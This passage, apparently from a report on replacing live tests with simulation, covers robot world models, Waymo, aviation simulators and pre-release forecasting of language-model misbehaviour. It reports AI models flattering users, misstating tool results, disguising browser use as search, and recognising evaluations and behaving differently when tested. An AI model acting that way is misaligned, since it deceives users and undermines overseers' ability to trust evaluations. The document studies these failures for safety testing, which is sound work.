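Ninety percent of the trials that failed in simulation also failed in reality, but success in simulation predicted real success little better than a coin toss. The five programs' average scores in simulation and in reality had a correlation of 0.90, while the correlation across individual trials was about 0.46. With the lower correlation, simulation would save at most about a fifth of the live trials needed to estimate a success rate.

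Other simulators show a similar pattern, though not always the same bias. *GSWorld* (2025), which builds its scenes from photographs, underestimated success rates. It gave 41 percent for a program that succeeded in 50 percent of real trials, and 43.5 percent for one that succeeded in 55 percent. Hickok's advice to treat simulated success as an upper limit is therefore sound for the simulator discussed above, but not for all simulators. *MANIGUARD* (2026) also measured how often a robot arm completed its task safely, for example without knocking something over. Simulated and real rates of safe success had a correlation of 0.88 across 12 combinations of program and condition, so the simulator could predict which program was safer, although it did not predict how unsafe each one was.

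How well simulated success rates match real ones also depends on the task. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 on general tasks but fell to 0.74 when the team included three that needed precision. In one general task, the real robot smoothly put a spoon in a bowl on the first try, while the simulated one often needed several attempts. Both usually succeeded, so their success rates agreed better than their behaviour did. In a precise task, the same difference changes the result, because a first miss can ruin the attempt. Soft objects need not be an obstacle, since *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) rebuilt them from real scenes and found correlations of at least 0.897.

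Simulated tests that rank robots' programs well in one laboratory can also fail to do so in another. SIMPLER, a well-known set of simulated tests from 2024, ranked real robots' programs well in its original trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared 11,800 simulated trials with 1,115 new real ones, and according to Hickok, SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one.

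Researchers often score rankings with a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each program, they find the programs that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs, and then average over all programs. Suppose a simulator swaps two of five programs whose real success rates are 50 and 40 percent, and gets everything else right:

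(0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.04

The measure barely penalises a simulator for confusing two nearly equal programs. That is reasonable for picking the best of a mixed group, but developers more often have to choose between last week's version and a slightly altered one. That choice is hard to make from live trials too. If two programs each succeed about half the time, 45 separate trials of each leave the difference between them uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

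### World models as test environments

Building a simulated kitchen by hand takes months, and ordinary physics software simulates cloth and liquids poorly. Since 2025, many teams have instead used a learned world model, a neural network that takes the current camera images and the robot's next movement and generates the images that should follow. The robot's control program reacts to the generated video. An early example, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), found that such a model preserved the relative ranking of control programs but had trouble realistically showing objects being handled.

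*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest studies. A team at Google DeepMind adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to simulate a two-armed robot, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's software. The simulator ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks, but the success rates it predicted were too low.

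The researchers then edited the starting images to add things that were not in the software's training data, and recreated the edited scenes on real tables. The model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce performance most, followed by a new background and then stray soft toys. It was less useful for comparing how well different versions of the software picked up unfamiliar objects, because every version did badly.

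The same method can be used to look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team repeated both scenes with props. This is strong evidence that a world model can reveal hazards worth checking, but the team did not search for hazards in reality to the same extent, so the tests don't show which ones the model misses. The simulated episodes also lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

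The characteristic weakness of these models is that they invent events. A video generator trained mostly on robots succeeding may show a cup rising with the gripper even though the fingers missed it. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls a model "failure-insensitive" when its predictions do not distinguish actions that work from actions that fail. According to Hickok's summary, the paper found that released models often predict success for actions known to have failed. *PlayWorld* (2026) tested 18 control programs and found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success, but it also shows that individual predictions can be far off when the model invents a success.

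Simulated video can look realistic and still make a poor test. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models using more than 324,000 short generated segments, chained into longer episodes. A model's usefulness for testing depended most on whether its video kept following the robot's commands over a long episode, rather than on how lifelike it looked at first. The researchers' recommendations led to a product of their own, so they have an interest in the finding, but it fits the small car's results, where the useful images were those that made the system behave as it did in reality.

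Settings that save computing time can also change how a simulation ranks robot programs. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three such programs in five world models. When the models took only two steps to generate each prediction, some ranked a program called Octo above one called OpenVLA, the reverse of their real-world order.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983 over six programs. Its world model received each program's sequence of movements along with the first image, so the program did not have to react to generated video. This avoids the feedback that makes learned systems hard to simulate, so the result is less informative about testing a program that has never controlled the real robot.

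These comparisons support using simulation to rank robot programs, but they give much less support for using it to measure success rates. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar view of world models. Even a ranking is doubtful for a program that behaves differently from the ones used to check the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new program may reach situations the simulator has never reproduced, or exploit a flaw in it. A large improvement in simulation is therefore a good reason to repeat some live trials, because a program that exploits such a flaw would show one too.

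### How Waymo combines the methods

Waymo has the longest public record of driverless service in the United States, and it uses simulation throughout. Its engineers replay and alter situations from real drives to check whether new software handles them. They also stage awkward encounters on closed tracks, with staff playing the other road users. In a 2022 study, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from an area of Arizona and put their software in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In simulation, the software avoided 75 percent of the crashes, compared with 62.5 percent for a model of an always-attentive human driver.

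In February 2026 the company announced its own world model, which generates camera images and laser readings, including for events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado. According to the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, outsiders would need to know whether such a model stays accurate when the car leaves the recorded path, whether other road users react believably, and whether the different sensors agree.

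Simulation has not replaced road testing. In a new city, Waymo typically starts with a trained employee behind the wheel, then sends cars out empty or with its own staff as passengers, and only later takes paying passengers. It uses recordings from each stage in its simulator.

Waymo's own figures through June 2026 put crashes with serious injuries 95 percent below the human benchmark, or 55 fewer. That implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent due to chance alone, which is still a large improvement, though errors in the benchmark would add to the uncertainty.

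This record is good evidence for the whole process, including supervised driving, gradual expansion and remote staff who advise the cars. It cannot show what simulation would have achieved alone, because Waymo has never released cars that it had tested only in simulation.

### Failures that Waymo found in service

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. The software had misjudged where the truck would go because the truck was pointing one way and moving another. Engineers could easily have added a badly towed truck to a simulator, but they would have had to think of it first. Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake, which shows why failures in a fleet are not independent.

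School buses are a different case because everyone knew about them. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and federal regulators opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that autumn. Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents. Waymo updated its software in November and formally recalled about 3,000 cars in December.

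Waymo's simulator probably included school buses, but the difficulty lay in the variations. In the Atlanta case, according to Waymo, the bus was partly blocking a driveway as the car pulled out, and the car could not see the lights or the sign. Engineers can simulate that view once they know it matters. More worryingly, the Austin district reported further illegal passes after the November update, and again after the recall. The corrected software had passed whatever tests Waymo used to check it, yet it still failed beside real buses. At that point, more simulated buses of the same kind would have added little, and the missing evidence came from a few mornings of driving behind real ones.

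On 20 December 2025 a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm what its sensors had detected before it moved. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service.

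This can happen suddenly. If 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes.

Even a very crude model of the whole fleet and its remote staff, without images, could have revealed this problem if somebody had asked what would happen when every car needed help at once. A driving simulator that tests one car at a time could not have, however good its images, and neither could early road service, because a small fleet sends too few requests. Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current size. A live test would have required switching off the traffic lights in a large part of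 a city, so simulation was the only practical way to rehearse this failure.

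## Language models and AI agents tested in simulated deployments

Waymo's early road service was too small to reveal the backlog that formed when every car needed help at once. A small live trial of a chatbot can also miss a fault if users like the faulty behavior.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour had generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of real users while the rest kept the old one, and those who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had chatted with the model reported that it felt slightly off. Despite these reports, OpenAI released the update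 on 24 and 25 April. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions in response to the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but no test measured it. One of the changes had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and the A/B test relied on similar signs of approval. Training and testing therefore both rested on the assumption that a reply users like is a good one. The episode is not evidence that live testing beats simulation, because the A/B test ran on real users and OpenAI measured the wrong thing. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and committed to blocking a release over doubts about the model's behaviour, even when the metrics look good.

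### Users, tools and stakes

A simulation of a language model at work has to imitate a user who reacts to the model's replies, tools the model can call, and the real consequences of its actions. The tools are programs that search the web, run code or edit files. Developers call a model an "AI agent" when it uses such tools to work through a task in many steps. A bank transfer in a test moves no money, and if the test contains signs of that, the model may act differently than it would with a real account.

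Each of the three can be real or simulated, and a simulation can get one right and another wrong. For example, a developer might combine real users' messages with simulated tools, or have a simulated customer talk to an agent that searches a real database.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

OpenAI's researchers get realistic users by reusing messages that real people have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

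1. The team picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, another language model follows fixed instructions and marks which replies show it. The share it marks becomes the forecast.
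5. After release, the same grader marks real replies from the new model, and the team compares the real rates with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked the old model to compare two phone contracts, read its answer and then asked which was cheaper over two years. The replay keeps the conversation up to and including that last question, and the new model answers it. The environment is only partly modelled because the user's messages are real, but nobody reads or reacts to the new reply. The team found no meaningful improvement in early attempts to simulate several turns.

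The method has advantages over tests that staff write themselves. The messages include requests no tester would have thought of, in roughly the proportions in which people make them. Using more computing power increases coverage. The new replies never reach users, so a bad one harms nobody. The fifth step also lets testers check the forecast, which few of the war games and weapons simulations described earlier allowed.

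Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which used GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. The team excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

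The only new kind of misbehaviour the audit had to find was one that OpenAI named calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while presenting the action as a search. The team later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and detected the behaviour, so the audit would have caught it before release. Detecting one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of an audit's sensitivity. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team calculated that it should have caught any kind that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit never misses a behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample.

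### Forecasts and outcomes

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, fabricated facts and false claims to have finished a task. They compared the replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Those tests cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Over three releases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

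Part of that lead comes from extremist content, which accounted for three of the 13 cases. The difficult prompts had produced no extremist replies from any model, so they could not predict a change. In the other ten cases, the replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine.

The replay can also forecast how often a behaviour will occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

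The correlation between the forecast and real rates is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

The replay did not beat that simple guess in the formal comparison the team had registered. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. They were closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the nine that changed less. A developer cannot use that split before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change. But the developer does know where the forecast differs from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, shown here as incidents per 100,000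 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Right direction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Yes |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Yes |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Yes |
| Claims of first-hand experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Yes |
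| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No |

Some of these forecasts were very good. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which a developer could not have predicted from the previous rates. But the replay also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when in fact it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

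The list of 20 behaviours does not include flattery. The closest entry to the GPT-4o problem is probably emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The forecast rate for emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1.

The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved its method and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were entirely retrospective. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing its forecasts with, and both corrections made the replay look worse. Those corrections count in the team's favour, as does publishing the failures, because outsiders cannot check private conversations.

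### Why the largest errors came from the environment

A forecast can go wrong because users start to ask for different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. All the rates below are for GPT-5.4:

forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

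The first factor on the right reflects the change in users' messages, because both replays use the same model and environment. The second reflects the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. Suppose replaying the old conversations gives 20 incidents per 100,000, replaying the new ones gives 25, and the real rate is 100. The forecast is then a fifth of the real rate, and 20/100 = 20/25 × 25/100 = 0.8 × 0.25. The environment accounts for most of the error, and the changed messages account for a small part.

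The real results followed this pattern for the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software, because they had generated the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since removed this mismatch. The worst forecast was for web browser use, which fits, since a replay has to imitate the browser.

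This is encouraging for simulation, because engineers can fix their own software but cannot control what users ask. However, the comparison covers only one switch between two similar models, and users had little reason to change their habits. For a typical behaviour, rates also varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, so the team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

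Developers can measure some of the environment's error before release by replaying the current model, whose real rates they already know. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 56.0. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4. Scaling the forecast up by the GPT-5.2 ratio raises it to about 54. This is similar to using a few live robot trials to correct many simulated ones, but it isn't reliable here, because the same scaling improves the forecasts for hate and violence but worsens those for sexual content and non-violent crime.

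### Imitation tools for coding agents

Replay is much harder when an agent uses tools. A chatbot can reply to a recorded message without using any outside system, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on what the earlier ones changed.

Suppose the old model ran a program's tests and read the results, while the new model edits a settings file first. The test results in the log no longer apply. If the new model then emails a customer, the log does not contain the customer's reply either. Running the new model on the live systems would supply the missing responses, but the customer would receive the email, so the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

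Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the response that each tool would probably have given. They used this method to replay the final stage of about 120,000 coding sessions with the newer GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees had originally run these sessions with GPT-5.4. To measure realism, they showed a judge, also built on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated version in 11.6 percent of pairs, whereas a judge that could not tell the two apart would pick it half the time.

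Four kinds of help raised the share to 49.5 percent. The imitation tools could consult the original session, so a command that had been run there got the same result, including any temporary network failure. They had a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in a sealed container where they could run harmless commands. They could look up how the same tools had responded in other sessions, and they had read-only access to network services. Each kind of help improved realism by itself, and the gains were cumulative.

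The 49.5 percent result shows that the sessions fooled one judge. That judge and the imitation tools used the same model, so they may have shared blind spots, and a better judge might tell the simulated sessions from real ones. World models for robots had already shown that a simulation can look convincing and still be a poor test. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, where the simulated rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. The replay also suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

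Simulated deployment works best where engineers can save a copy of the agent's environment, as they can with code. With read-only access, a simulator can check what an account contains before a payment, but it has to invent the payee's response.

### How easily models recognise a test

Unlike a torpedo or a rocket, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave better than usual, because its training rewarded good behaviour under observation, or worse, because its actions can do no real harm.

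Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. In the second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In the third, a monitor searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how people might oversee or grade the model.

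| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Real users sometimes make similar requests or paste in their homework, which explains most of the 5.4 percent. By this measure, replayed conversations are about as natural as real ones, as expected, since everything but the last reply is real.

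*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only whether models recognise a test when asked, which it distinguishes from considering the possibility unprompted and acting on it. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best of nine leading models scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

Testers cannot rely on replays to learn whether a model would do something drastic, because ordinary conversations hardly ever offer the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds such opportunities from scratch. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) imitated a coding assistant inside an AI company, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating both the user and the tools. They closely copied the real assistant's tools and instructions. On ordinary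 coding tasks, the models they tested could hardly tell these sessions from real ones. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The institute then gave four models a chance to sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, but the sessions still looked more test-like than real work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 percent of scenarios when it did not write out its reasoning and 17.1 percent when it did. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 percent, respectively.

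Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by a clumsy test environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. A more realistic environment can remove the first kind. A task that looks suspicious in a test might also look suspicious in real use, in which case the test would still be representative. This is a reasonable defence of their method, but it does not cover a model that sabotages work only when it is very confident it won't be caught, a possibility they acknowledge.

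### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Some of the evidence that models can look safer when they recognise a test comes from experiments on their internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, discusses an experiment Anthropic published with Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened. But the suppression may also have made the model worse at noticing harmful requests, which would increase misbehaviour without any change in how the model treats tests.

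A LessWrong post, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK institute on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The output of newer models more often includes a statement that the model is being tested, and this inflates their measured safety.

*SayDo* (2026), which had language models control simulated robots in hazardous tasks, produced less clear results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested and in 39 percent of the others. Yet the researchers saw no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but guessed that it was probably meant to pour a liquid, and poured it.

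That episode suggests that a model's behavior depends partly on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined this by giving harmful requests to the model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. The researchers then inserted sentences expressing one view or the other at the start of the reasoning, and 10 of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. A tester who only counts mentions of testing would miss this difference, because one kind of suspicion raises compliance and the other lowers it.

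*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open-weight models and found that most of the measures did not correlate with one another. The one strong correlation was reassuring, because the models best at detecting tests were also the least affected by how a harmful request was framed.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal inside each of six open-weight models that separates test prompts from real users' messages. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies gave no hint that the model recognised a test, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which replies did. The test prompts included school maths problems, so the signal may partly reflect the form of the question. Even so, a model's silence is weak evidence that it has not recognised a test. *Beam Model Technical Report*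 (2026), which describes another developer's model, gives the same caution while comparing stated awareness in tests and in live traffic, much as OpenAI does.

The effect of a model's awareness of being tested differs between models and between kinds of suspicion, so testers cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model referred to testing so often.

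### Simulated customers

Companies that sell AI customer-service agents often test them by having another language model play the customer. Unlike a replayed message, the simulated customer can hold a whole conversation, and it costs far less than hiring a person.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a common test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order. People and simulators received the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same agent. The agent passed the benchmark's automatic check in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent.

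The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short and 49 percent were polite, compared with 29 percent and 15 percent of people's messages. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes one task from the study, returning an air purifier. The person typed a name and postcode, was unsure which order it was and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns.

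The agent scored lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, apparently because the models played their parts badly. In a small trial, the team wrote instructions for a simulator based on its findings about real customers. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The automatic check for success, which compares the final database with the expected result, was itself a poor model of what customers want. People judged 70.6 percent of the attempts it failed to be successful, and 33 percent of the attempts it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

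These participants were paid to play a part, so they had no reason to lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied real customers who could lose interest, using records from a matchmaking company in China. The company used an AI model to sell its service, mostly to parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of the 2,790 conversations.

Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each. At each point, he gave a simulator the conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. Both messages followed the same history and had the same grader, so a grader that rated every message too generously would not affect the comparison.

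Customers who never bought were resisting in 25.1 percent of their real messages but only 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. They were considering a purchase in 21.9 percent of the real messages and 40.1 percent of the simulated ones. A typical real customer wrote about being busy, while the simulated one asked about the price. For customers who did buy, the simulation got the average position on the scale nearly right. But it also overstated how often they were considering a purchase, at 46.6 percent of messages instead of 33.7 percent, so errors in different directions must partly have cancelled out.

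Chen tried to correct the simulator by telling it that it could be bored or impatient. The average error over all customers almost vanished, but the simulator had become more resistant when playing every customer, including those who went on to buy. A company that checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the simulator was fixed.

The error could also lead a company to choose the wrong sales agent. After a sales pitch, 75 percent of simulated customers' messages showed them considering a purchase, compared with 45 percent of real customers' messages. After a neutral question, there was almost no difference between the two groups. Testing in the simulator would therefore overrate a pushy agent more than a patient one.

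Chen's evidence comes from one service in one country. No person checked the grader's labels, though the result held with a second grader and a second simulator from another company. His method may understate the problem, because he compared only points where the real customer had replied and so left out the points where customers stopped writing.

The difficulty extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap in behavior between real people and 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks, and narrowed it somewhat by combining simulators with different strengths.

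Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for quick, repeatable comparisons of many agents. They suggest that people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. Simulated users are better suited to replacing part of live testing in this way than to predicting a success rate on their own.

### Rare failures, new abilities and the first release

Replaying real messages avoids the problem of the over-polite customer, but it can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10 percent chance of containing one. The sampling methods for rare events described earlier could help, but only if testers know which conversations to oversample. OpenAI presents replay as a supplement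 to testers' deliberate attacks on the model, not a substitute.

Old conversations also contain only the requests that people thought worth making to the old model. If a new model can manage a user's investments and its predecessor could not, few earlier users will have given the old model access to an account, so replaying even millions of their messages will barely test the new ability. The GPT-5 models were similar enough for their users' habits to carry over, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a large change in what a model can do.

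The grader also relies mainly on the model's reasoning to detect several of the tracked behaviours, such as presenting a claim as true after reasoning that it is false. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, the grader will miss more of these behaviours, both before and after release. The forecast could then match the rate measured after release even though both are too low.

The method also depends on an earlier live release, because it replays conversations that people had with a similar product. People without access to a company's private records can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through each of three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64 percent of cases, they correctly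 identified which of two models would misbehave less. That is useful for auditing an ordinary chatbot, but WildChat has no sessions in which an agent edits files or spends money. The first developer of a new kind of agent has no such sessions either, and can collect them only by letting some people use the agent, usually through a staged release.

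## What laws and standards accept in place of a live test

The first developer of a new kind of AI agent has no old records to replay and no settled rule on how much real use to allow before a wide release. Regulators in older fields have written such rules and have had decades to see which ones let failures through, so what they accept in place of a live test is useful evidence about simulation. The evidence is indirect, because rules also reflect what tests cost and who has influence over the people writing them. A regulator that has always required a live test also never learns what would have happened without one.

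### Pilots who learn an airliner in a simulator

An airline pilot in the United States can learn to fly a new type of airliner without leaving the ground. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may then be a scheduled service with passengers on board.

US rules grade full flight simulators from A to D. A Level D simulator has a copy of the cockpit, a wide view of the outside world and a platform that tilts and shakes. The Code of Federal Regulations lets airlines use one for all flight training and checking on a new aircraft type, including the licence test. Only three items have to take place in the aircraft: some exercises while it is parked, a period of supervised flying called operating experience, and a line check, in which an examiner watches a captain fly an ordinary route. Operating experience, which can take up to 25 hours on a jet, works much like a staged release.

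Regulators reached this point gradually. According to the Federal Register (1996), a 1973 rule moved parts of the captain's check into simulators, but only for pilots who also made two landings in the aircraft. A 1980 rule went much further. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, based it on the success of an earlier programme for approving simulators for landings, on studies with the industry and on a review of the technology. Safety was one motive, since a crew can practise an engine failure at take-off in a simulator without risking a crash. FAA's *Airmen certification*, a later notice, also lists reductions in fuel use, noise, pollution and air traffic.

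To be accepted, the simulator has to reproduce manoeuvres recorded in the real aircraft, within set tolerances. In a normal take-off, for example, its airspeed has to stay within 3 knots of the recording and its pitch within 1.5 degrees. Operators repeat these comparisons through the year, and government inspectors return regularly. An airline also needs approval for its whole training programme, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix H to Part 121*.

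The pilots have to be experienced too. Under the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, an applicant for a jet rating can take the entire test in a simulator of Level C or above if they meet one of several experience requirements. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a reprint of the rule, lists 1,000 hours in two other jet types as one of these requirements. Applicants with less experience can still use the simulator, but their rating is restricted until they have flown 25 hours under supervision. Since 2013, newly hired US airline pilots have also needed an airline transport licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Simulator training therefore only has to cover how this aircraft differs from others the pilot has flown.

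This is the widest official acceptance of simulation in any of these fields, but it applies to training pilots, not to testing aircraft. Before an airline trains anyone, the manufacturer's test pilots have usually flown the new type for thousands of hours, and the simulator's data come from those flights. The rule is good evidence that people can learn to operate a well-measured machine in simulation, but it doesn't support releasing a machine that nobody has measured.

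### Stalls and the Boeing 737 MAX

Even a Level D simulator is reliable only in conditions where test pilots have collected data. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Stalls are dangerous to fly and vary from one attempt to the next, so there is little data on them. For decades the standards required simulators to be tested only up to about the start of a stall. Beyond that point the software extrapolated, so a simulated aircraft could be easier to recover than a real one. Pilots trained mainly to respond to the first warning of a stall.

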